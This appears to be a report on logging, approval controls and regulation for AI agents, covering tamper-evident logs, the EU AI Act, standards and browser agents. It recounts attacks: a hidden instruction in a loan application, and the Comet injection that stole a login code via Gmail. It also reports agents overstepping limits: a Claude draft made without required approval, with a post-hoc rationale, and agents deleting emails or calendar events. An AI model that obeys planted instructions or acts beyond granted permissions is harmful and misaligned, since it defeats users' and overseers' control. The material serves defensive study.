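Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because if someone removes records 4 and 5, the remaining three still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an agent safeguard for genetic design, therefore recommends keeping the latest fingerprint and the number of entries outside the system. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a related weakness in a simple chain, in which each entry stores only the fingerprint of the previous one. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions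 in a log of 10,000, and the chain revealed the change at all but the last entry in the log, because no later entry contained its fingerprint.

### Where to keep the copy

A copy of the log on another of the company's own servers protects against an outside attacker or a dishonest employee with limited access, but it does not help the supplier or the bank if they suspect the company itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which accept new entries but no changes. If the operator runs such a log, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

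When software digitally signs each entry with a secret key, someone without the key cannot rebuild the chain. But the company usually holds the key, so it could still sign a false history. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their four-level scale of integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected logs.

The copy could go outside the company to an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain, so that two organisations in a dispute can check a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. They publish one fingerprint per batch of entries. They estimate that batches of 100 would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. At one entry a second, someone who took over the system could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds undetected. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds but raise the cost to $22.95. They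 consider ordinary write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

Protecting records against undetected changes adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, an enforcement point that checks each tool call and writes a signed, chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Even so, only two of the approaches they surveyed had this protection.

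### Janus: recording the decision before the action

The order of logging and acting also matters. If an agent pays first and logs afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no record. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that logs first. (A separate research tool for managing agents' permissions has the same name.) Before allowing an action, the system saves the agent's proposal, any answer from a person or a checking program, and the resulting decision in a signed hash chain. The component that decides can use only facts already in the log. An auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can therefore reproduce each decision without running the model.

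Janus can enforce this order through its MCP proxy, which holds a tool call until the record is safely on disk. Developers can instead build Janus into the agent's own program, which then waits for permission before acting, but a program that ignores a refusal can still act.

Arslan tested whether the log survives crashes by repeatedly killing the process that writes it. Over 72 hours, 81,033 crashes and restarts damaged no records. A separate checking program verified a log of 100 million events in just over four minutes. The median delay to each action was about 5 milliseconds under light load, but the delay exceeded Arslan's limit of 25 milliseconds when many agents worked at once.

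The loan experiment used 50 invented applications to a lender whose limit was €5,000. In separate steps, a language model extracted the amount from each application and recommended whether to approve the loan. Arslan then gave the same model outputs to two agents. The plain agent paid whenever the model recommended approval. The agent with Janus also needed a decision from a fixed program that compared the extracted amount with the limit.

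| Test | Over-limit loans approved | Plain agent paid | Agent with Janus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions stated the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The instructions omitted the limit and, by mistake, the currency unit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The instructions omitted only the limit | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A program approved everything, using amounts from the first test | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A program approved everything, using amounts from the second test | 21 | 21 | 0 |

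Three of the six loans in the third test involved no prompt injection, and the model still labeled requests such as €15,000 for solar panels reasonable. Arslan acknowledges that the zeros in the last column do not show that Janus makes better decisions, because the plain agent would also have paid none of these loans if it had used the same three-line check. Janus did add evidence, because an auditor could reproduce all 178 of its recorded decisions in the third test from the log.

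The experiment also exposed Janus's main weakness. It compares the extracted amount with the limit but cannot check whether that amount matches the application. One application for €40,000 contained a hidden instruction that led the model to extract €4,000. The model declined this loan for another reason in the first test, but the agent with Janus paid it when a program approved everything. Across those last two tests, the agent paid seven loans on amounts that the applications did not support. Similarly, Janus could record the fraudster's account number correctly and still let the payment through, unless a separate check compared the number with the supplier records.

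While designing the experiment, Arslan found that if a person approved an amount of 100 and the agent then changed its proposal to 1,000,000, Janus would count the approval for the new amount. The audit missed the switch because each record was valid on its own, and only comparing the records revealed it. Arslan's first repair could be bypassed in five ways, which later versions closed. An auditor of the false invoice should likewise compare the approved payment with the one made, not just confirm that both records exist.

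These results come from one model and 50 applications that Arslan wrote, and nobody else has yet used Janus in practice. The loan tests used the version that relies on the agent's program to obey. Arslan has not built a way to publish the latest fingerprint elsewhere, so whoever holds the signing key could still write a consistent false history.

### What a log cannot show

A signature on the manager's approval proves that someone used the manager's key, but not that the manager noticed the account number or meant to pay a stranger. Surapani and colleagues argue that better cryptography cannot solve this problem, because a person approves a general goal and a model decides what that means in practice. A logged copy of a clear approval screen is better evidence of what the manager knew, though still indirect. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues leaves open how to tie an agent's actions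 to a person's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny.

The log can show what a model read and wrote, but not why it chose an action. Many models write out their reasoning, and a deployer could save that text. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their records because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Even when the text is available, it is only the model's account of its reasons, and it may be no more reliable than the explanation Yue's agent gave for its deletions.

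A recorder also misses any action that does not pass through it. If the agent finds a bank password and pays through the bank's website, the company's log may be unaltered and still not show the payment. The best check is a record that the agent's software does not produce, such as the bank statement. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the recording software was running unmodified, though an agent might still find a way to act without going through that software. An attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can also add false entries, and the hash chain will preserve them without showing that they are false.

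When records are missing, investigators can sometimes work out part of what happened. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of word fragments to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 22–24% on a separate measure of attribution, while other methods scored at most about 4%. The deployer has to add the signal before anything goes wrong, and the method cannot show whether an action broke a rule.

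### Complete records and private data

The fields that make a log useful also make it sensitive. To explain one payment, the company may have to keep the email, the supplier's bank details and whatever else the agent read at the time, including messages from people unconnected to the invoice. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log is an attractive target for thieves. Showing it to an auditor or a business partner could also breach the privacy laws that the audit is meant to check compliance with.

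Common logging tools often leave content out for this reason. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a widely used format for recording what AI software does. The version published before the project moved it to a separate repository was still in development. It made recording the model's messages optional and warned that they were likely to contain personal data. A company that accepts this default protects the people it corresponds with, but it may later be unable to tell where an account number came from.

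One compromise is to keep the content encrypted and separate, and put only its fingerprint in the chain. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. The company also holds a broader key for each batch of events, and a court that obtained it could read the whole batch. A fingerprint can also reveal a short value, such as an account number, because someone could hash every possibility until one matched. Such values need more protection than a simple hash.

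The same separation allows old content to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that erases the content but keeps the fingerprints and decisions, so the chain remains valid. The company can still prove that it approved a payment at 14:15, but not what the email said. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying a key may not count as erasure under European privacy law, especially if the remaining details could still identify someone. Companies therefore have to decide how long to keep the content in case an investigation needs it, within any retention period the law sets.

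### Reviewing the log in time

The record of the false invoice contained a warning from 14:12, when the rule flagged an unfamiliar account. If nobody reads that warning until the supplier complains, the company can use the log to explain the loss but probably not to recover the money. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the delay between a violation and when someone establishes that it happened. For payments, the company needs to keep that delay shorter than the time its bank has to recall a transfer.

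People cannot read every log entry, and anyone who tried would probably tire of it, as approvers tire of prompts. Software can search for specific problems and alert a person, for example when a payment goes to an account outside the supplier records or when the approved call differs from the one that ran. Surapani and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, which could reveal problems that no rule covers. Such comparisons can raise false alarms, and they can also miss problems, since a single payment of $4,800 to a known supplier's name might look normal.

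Whoever receives the alert must be able to contact the bank, suspend the agent's access and hold any other payments to the same account. The alert should go to someone other than the manager who approved the payment, since that manager has already seen both account numbers and missed the difference. Comparing the bank statement with the log each day would also catch payments that bypassed the recorder, because they would appear only on the statement.

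## What general AI law and security standards require

General AI law would not have required the company to keep the records that explain the false invoice. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest such law, requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and paying suppliers is not on its list of high-risk uses. The same agent would probably come under those rules if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

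### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classes a system by its intended purpose, so autonomy alone does not make an agent high-risk. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

The EU AI Act classes an agent as high-risk in two cases. The agent may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (April 2026) gives the examples of agents that score credit applications, filter CVs or triage emergency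 calls. It also says developers' agents are "probably high-risk", which seems too strong because an agent that writes code, sorts email or pays suppliers does not normally have a listed purpose.

When the European Commission adds uses to Annex III, it must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily people can correct its results. These criteria suit agents well, but the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, allows additions only within the areas already listed. Covering payment agents in general would therefore require new legislation.

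A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If a company buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the company the provider, with heavier duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help in such cases by handing over technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A company should therefore read the vendor's terms before it uses an agent for a new kind of work.

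The provider of a high-risk agent must also have written agreements with the suppliers of the agent's tools and components, covering the information and access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, and this exemption covers many of the tools agents use.

The July regulation added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act only in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, and it created no separate duties for agents.

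### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. For an agent in a hiring department, they might apply like this:

| Condition | Work that might qualify |
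|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Renaming application files and sorting them by date |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Correcting the grammar of a manager's written assessment |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter | Flagging that one manager's scores have drifted from earlier ones |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating certificates for the person who will judge them |

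An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. An agent that reads CVs and writes a note on each candidate's suitability would almost certainly be profiling, even if a manager makes every decision.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document the assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The July regulation shortened the registration form but still requires registration.

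Help Net Security considers the exemption hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would limit a provider's ability to claim it by dividing a hiring agent into sub-agents that each do a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields explains that the draft also covers agents that coordinate through connected actions. A component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A sub-agent that translates certificates might pass this test if it also served other departments, but one that extracts the facts another sub-agent uses to rank people would not.

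The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for these guidelines, but the Commission published only a draft in May. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 June as the end of the consultation. Even final guidelines would only interpret the Act, and the courts would have final authority over its meaning.

### The dates now in force

No company has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The July regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems.

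| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many guides written before July still give the earlier dates. Help Net Security's article does too, but it mentions that a delay was being negotiated.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

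This exemption is awkward to apply to agents because their vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year. A new model can change an agent's behaviour more than a redesigned interface would, but the regulation does not specify whether such a replacement counts as a significant change of design. A deployer that relies on the exemption would be wise to record which versions it used and when.

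### What the Act requires of logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so notes that an employee writes by hand do not suffice. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
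- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer to monitor it in use

The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has to decide whether the three purposes require logging the full tool call, the source of each value, the approval screen or the chain of delegation. A provider could argue that a much less detailed record than Bindschaedler and colleagues propose is enough.

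Article 12 also does not require protection against tampering. A Help Net Security article argues that a log someone could silently alter has no value as evidence, and recommends signing each action with a key the agent does not hold. The writer is building a product that does this. The advice is sound, but the claim about evidence is too strong, since courts often accept ordinary business records without cryptographic signatures.

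Article 19 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. A company that rejects applicants may need to keep its logs for longer than six months if those applicants can still bring a claim after that.

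Both duties apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls. If the vendor hosts the agent and the company runs the applicant database, each keeps its own logs. Neither article requires a shared trace identifier to link them, so the vendor and the company could both comply and still be unable to reconstruct a decision from their combined logs.

### What the Act requires of human oversight

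Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
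- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These rules generally do not require a person to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could have a person approve every action, approve a plan, or supervise the system with a stop control.

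That choice can be narrower when an action cannot be undone. A manager can reverse a low score before anyone acts on it, but cannot take back a rejection email that an applicant has already read. For actions like the email, requiring approval first may be the only practical way to let the manager override the agent. Orders sent by chat, like Yue's, would not be a reliable stop control.

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell the affected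 workers. Deployers must also tell people if an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

The Act sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, though Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. A deployer could train its reviewers, give them full authority and still have ineffective review. Regulators and courts have yet to settle whether that would breach the requirement for effective oversight.

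The Act also has no explicit rule of least privilege. The nearest provision is Article 9, which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Removing a hiring agent's power to send rejections would be an obvious way to do that, but the Act leaves the choice of measure to the provider. Surapani and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which every consequential action must be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

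Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, and the July regulation extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act omits. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that neither was complete. ISO/IEC 24970 was at the Draft International Standard stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote.

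Standards are voluntary, even once final. But if a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A draft gives no such presumption, nor does an international standard that the EU has not adopted this way. A developer who builds to today's drafts may save work later, but has no legal protection if the final text differs.

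### Singapore's framework and NIST's overlays

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites it as an example of a framework written specifically for agents. The framework is voluntary. It has no high-risk class, so its advice covers the invoice agent as well as a hiring agent.

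The framework advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents and to limit their autonomy and access to tools and data before deployment. It also recommends defining important checkpoints where a person must decide, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and warns about automation bias. To make actions traceable, organisations should give agents identities linked to someone accountable and monitor them in use. A company that followed this advice would probably require approval for a payment to a new account. The framework does not prescribe a log format or an approval screen, so the company would still have to decide what the approver sees.

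In the United States, NIST plans to publish security control overlays for AI, separately from the NCCoE's project on agent identity. An overlay selects controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue federal agencies already use to protect their systems, and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST announced the series in August 2025, with one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. In that announcement, NIST described the uses the overlays would cover but did not yet select the controls.

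The catalogue is more specific than the AI Act. It includes controls for least privilege, separation of duties and two-person approval of actions the organisation chooses. Its audit-record control requires each record to give the type of event, time, place, source, outcome and identities involved. These controls were not written for language models, so a record that names only the service account could meet the identity requirement. An overlay for systems with several agents would be useful if it required the record to name the employee and every agent in the chain.

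US information security law requires federal agencies to apply the catalogue's baseline controls. Private companies may use the catalogue voluntarily, but government contracts require some to do so. The planned overlays add no duties for other businesses.

### Three levels of testing a control

A company can satisfy much of this guidance on paper by adopting the rule "high-risk actions require human approval". According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, such a rule describes an intention and does not show what happens in practice. The article applies a distinction auditors have long drawn between a control's design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness.

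A control is well designed if it would prevent the problem when everyone follows it. It is implemented if the company has put it into use. It operates effectively if it has worked consistently over a period. For the approval rule on the invoice agent, an auditor might look for this evidence:

| Level | What the auditor asks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Would this rule stop a payment to a false account? | A definition of "high-risk" that covers new accounts; a named approver with authority to refuse; a screen that shows the old and new account numbers; an approval that covers only the exact payment |
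| Implementation | Is the rule in force for this agent? | The enforcement point's current settings; a test payment that the software holds; proof that the agent cannot change the rule or pay by another route |
| Operating effectiveness | Did it work every time this year? | Bank payments matched to earlier approvals; refusals and exceptions; a history of rule changes; results from planted false invoices |

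The rule can fail at any of these levels. If "high-risk" means only payments above $5,000, the design is poor, because the $4,800 invoice needs no approval. If the policy includes new accounts but nobody has updated the software, the company has not implemented the policy. If the software holds the payment and a manager approves it without looking, the control fails, even though its design and implementation may be sound.

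The Mondaq article also lists practical questions about any such control, including what triggers it, who acts, what they see and when they act. It notes that a reviewer's authority depends on working conditions, since someone who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day has little real power to refuse.

To test operating effectiveness, the auditor should take the list of payments from the bank rather than from the agent's log, and check that each payment has a valid approval dated before it.

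Checking a small sample can miss failures. Suppose 5% of the payments that needed approval went out without it, and the auditor checks 25 at random from a large number. The probability that the sample contains none of the failures is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

so the auditor would miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. With 60 payments, the figure falls to about 5%. Software can compare every payment with the approval records at little cost, which leaves the auditor more time to examine whether the approvals were any good. Matching alone would pass the false invoice, since the manager did approve it. Planted false invoices are a better test of whether managers read what they approve.

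### What a report or certificate covers

Vendors often answer questions about an agent's safety with a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. These documents assess different things, and most contain little information about a particular agent.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's examination of a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are in place and suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the tests and any failures.

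ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. To be certified, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks them and corrects problems. The listed controls include access rights, segregation of duties and logging, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI, including assessments of how a system could affect people. Its controls include deciding when to log events, which should include at least the time the system is in use. Audits under both standards rely partly on sampling, and a certificate does not show how a specific approval rule performed.

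Any of these documents can provide evidence about an agent if the agent falls within its scope and the auditor examined the relevant control. A Type 2 report is the most useful because it shows whether the accountant tested approval of the agent's actions and what the tests found. A certificate usually describes only the scope, such as "development and operation of cloud services", so a customer would need the underlying audit evidence.

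Even a good report from the agent's vendor does not cover how the customer set up the agent. SOC 2 reports commonly list controls that the vendor expects customers to operate themselves, such as assigning access rights. If a customer let its agent pay any account and lost money as a result, the vendor's report could be accurate but irrelevant to the loss. Reports also cover a past period, and the vendor may have changed the model or added tools since.

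### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Scope | Force | Permission | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | Binding law; these rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Reduce risks by design; no explicit least privilege | Effective oversight; prior approval not generally required | Automatic logs for three purposes, kept at least six months |
| prEN 18229-1 | AI logging and human oversight | Draft as of April 2026 | Not its subject | Meant to add detail on oversight | Meant to add detail |
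| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Draft as of April 2026 | Not its subject | Not its subject | Meant to add detail |
| Singapore's framework | AI agents of any kind | Voluntary | Limit autonomy, tools and data | Checkpoints for important actions | Traceable identities and monitoring |
| NIST overlays | Single agents and systems of several agents | Planned guidance | Catalogue includes least privilege | Catalogue includes approval by two people | Catalogue lists the contents of a record |
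| SOC 2 | The service and controls in the report | Voluntary; customers may demand it | Tests the company's own controls | Only if it is one of those controls | Tests the company's own controls |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's security management | Voluntary; customers may demand it | Access controls chosen by risk | No specific rule for agents | Logging chosen by risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management | Voluntary; customers may demand it | Controls chosen by risk | No fixed approval design | Event logs at least while in use |

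Companies can make more specific rules binding by writing them into a contract. Mayer Brown suggests that a contract for an agent define an authorised action profile, which would list the agent's purpose, the systems it can reach, and what it may do without approval, may do only with approval, and must never do. The contract would also require the vendor to keep logs that let the customer reconstruct the agent's actions and check them against the profile.

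The profile's wording would determine who bears the loss from the false invoice. If the profile allows "payments to known suppliers up to $5,000", the vendor can argue that the agent stayed within it, because the invoice bore a known supplier's name. If the profile requires approval for payments to any account not in the supplier records, paying the invoice without approval would exceed it. The company could then claim a breach, provided the contract makes the vendor responsible for enforcing that limit. The claim would be much weaker if the company's own manager approved the payment.

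## Agents in browsers and office suites

An agent that works in an employee's browser can reach every site where the employee has logged in, even if a contract lists the systems it may reach. If the company's mail, bank and supplier portal are open, the agent can use all three without a token that identifies the agent or a scope that limits its access.

### What a logged-in session gives an agent

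When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests. The website treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user. An agent that clicks and types in the same browser therefore acts under the user's login, and the website logs the agent's actions as the user's.

Sharma and Grossman describe this access as all-or-nothing. An agent that opens a web calendar to check one date can also read the other entries on the page. It may also be able to do much more than the user intended. In their example, an agent asked to find room for a meeting makes room by deleting existing events.

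An agent in a browser can carry data between websites that the browser otherwise keeps separate. The same-origin policy prevents code on one website from reading the pages of another, so a malicious page cannot read a bank account open in the next tab. But the policy restricts only the code that pages run. An agent is not part of any page, so it can read what is on the screen in one tab and type it into another, as the user might.

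Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated the problem in August 2025 with Perplexity's browser, Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise the page, the assistant followed the instructions. It found the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted both in a reply on Reddit. Each website received an ordinary request from a logged-in user. The login code gave no protection because the agent could read the mailbox where the code was sent.

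An agent could copy the false account number from the email into the bank's payment form in the same way, even without hidden instructions. With no "pay_supplier" call to check, the company's software would have to recognise the payment form and read the account number in it before the agent submitted it.

### Site limits, confirmations and activity records

In December 2025, Google's Chrome security team published a design that restricts how data moves between websites. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content decides whether to add a site. Such a component would probably have kept the agent out of Gmail in Brave's attack, because Gmail has nothing to do with summarising a Reddit page.

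The same design includes an automated reviewer that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The reviewer receives a description of the action but not the page. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, makes a payment or sends a message. The site lists would not stop the false invoice, because the agent needs access to both the mailbox and the bank to do the task. The payment confirmation would be the last check, and it would help only if it showed that the account number was new.

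Anthropic released a Chrome extension for Claude as a preview in August 2025. Users granted access site by site, and the extension asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. It also blocked whole categories of website, including financial services, so the agent could not reach a user's bank. In Anthropic's tests, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without its defences and 11.2% with them. Its newer models have since done far better, but a block on bank sites still works when the model fails to resist an attack.

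OpenAI's Atlas browser, released in October 2025, let users run the agent logged out. Without session cookies, the agent could compare prices but could not order anything from the user's accounts. Of the controls described here, this was the closest to least privilege. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, the agent paused unless the user was watching. It could not download files or install extensions. OpenAI had also trained the agent to request confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases, but this is not an enforced limit because whether a request appears depends on the model's output.

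All three companies show the user what the agent is doing, and Chrome keeps a work log of its steps. This helps a user who is watching, but others can't rely on it as an audit log because it may sit in a conversation that the user can delete. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned business customers that the browser sent no records to their compliance monitoring interface and that OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO assessments did not cover it. A company that used Atlas then would have had to reconstruct the agent's actions from the websites' logs, which identify only the employee.

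### Five commercial agents under test

Michael and Roesner tested whether such settings do what their names suggest. In late May and early June 2026, they examined the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account, granted it a few permissions, and gave it tasks it should have been able to do. They then repeated the tasks under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

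| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | It asked every time, and the researchers found no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It used a remote browser freely, including to reach Gmail |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking |
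| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder | The user could not withdraw access once granted |
| Codex | Approval by the user or an automated reviewer | The reviewer was off by default, and applied to every tool in a session when on |

The largest difference in permissions was between ChatGPT's two modes. In chat mode, the user had to approve every action covered by a permission setting. In agent mode, the model controlled a browser on a remote computer, and the researchers could not set any permissions for it, so it could take actions without the approval that chat mode required. If a company required approval for email in chat mode, an employee could have bypassed that requirement by switching to agent mode.

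The Claude chatbot's fault is harder for a user to notice. With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, as was the explanation Yue received for the deletions in her inbox, but the log confirms that Claude did not ask for approval. The researchers reproduced the fault at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

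An unsent draft does little harm, and a user who has just requested one may not want to be asked again. But this behavior doesn't match the setting's description, and users cannot tell which other actions it might allow without approval. The only stricter option was to block the tool completely. A deployer that had promised an auditor that a person approves each action could have cited the setting in good faith and been wrong.

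Cowork's warning about deleting files suggested that permission would end with the task. New sessions did start without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and regained access when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently withdraw permission only by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, if it offered a way.

In one case, the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email worded like a common prompt injection, and it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. Here a hidden check made the agent stricter, which is safer than silent approval, but the user again had no control over the decision.

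Because the products are closed, Michael and Roesner could observe only how the products behaved, and they tried only a few tasks. Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic made automated review the default in October, so users of the affected apps can at least know that a model may be deciding for them. The paper reports neither a reply from Anthropic about the draft nor a fix, so a deployer that depends on "Needs approval" should test it with a harmless action and check the log.

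A wider survey by Zhang and Wang, presented in April 2026, found similar problems across 18 commercial web agents. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, the permissions were too coarse, and options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive. Users' on-screen choices also did not always match the access the agent received.

Two users make a comparable accusation about Comet in a pending lawsuit. They allege that Perplexity kept collecting the addresses of the sites they visited after they had switched the collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. They filed the suit in late November 2026, and no court has tested the claim.

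### When the website objects

Users of Perplexity's Comet browser wanted its assistant to shop from their Amazon accounts, but Amazon objected. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's agents could not enter its store, and it repeated the objection after the launch. The companies disagreed mainly about whether the assistant should be identified to Amazon. A browser sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that describes the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the assistant was active, so Amazon could not easily identify and block it.

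Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and thereby caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence for the claim and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site.

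The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August. The opinion by Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, depends on the meaning of "access" and on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon, as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers.

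Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not choose its own steps, whereas the assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for the assistant's actions. The judges sided with Perplexity on this point. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The judges considered the assistant a tool, so they concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help.

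Earlier cases gave the judges little guidance. The same court had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to trigger messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but it had assumed access without discussing it. In another case, a district court found no violation when a browser extension passively copied data that Facebook had already sent to the user. The judges acknowledged that Comet's assistant does more than that extension did.

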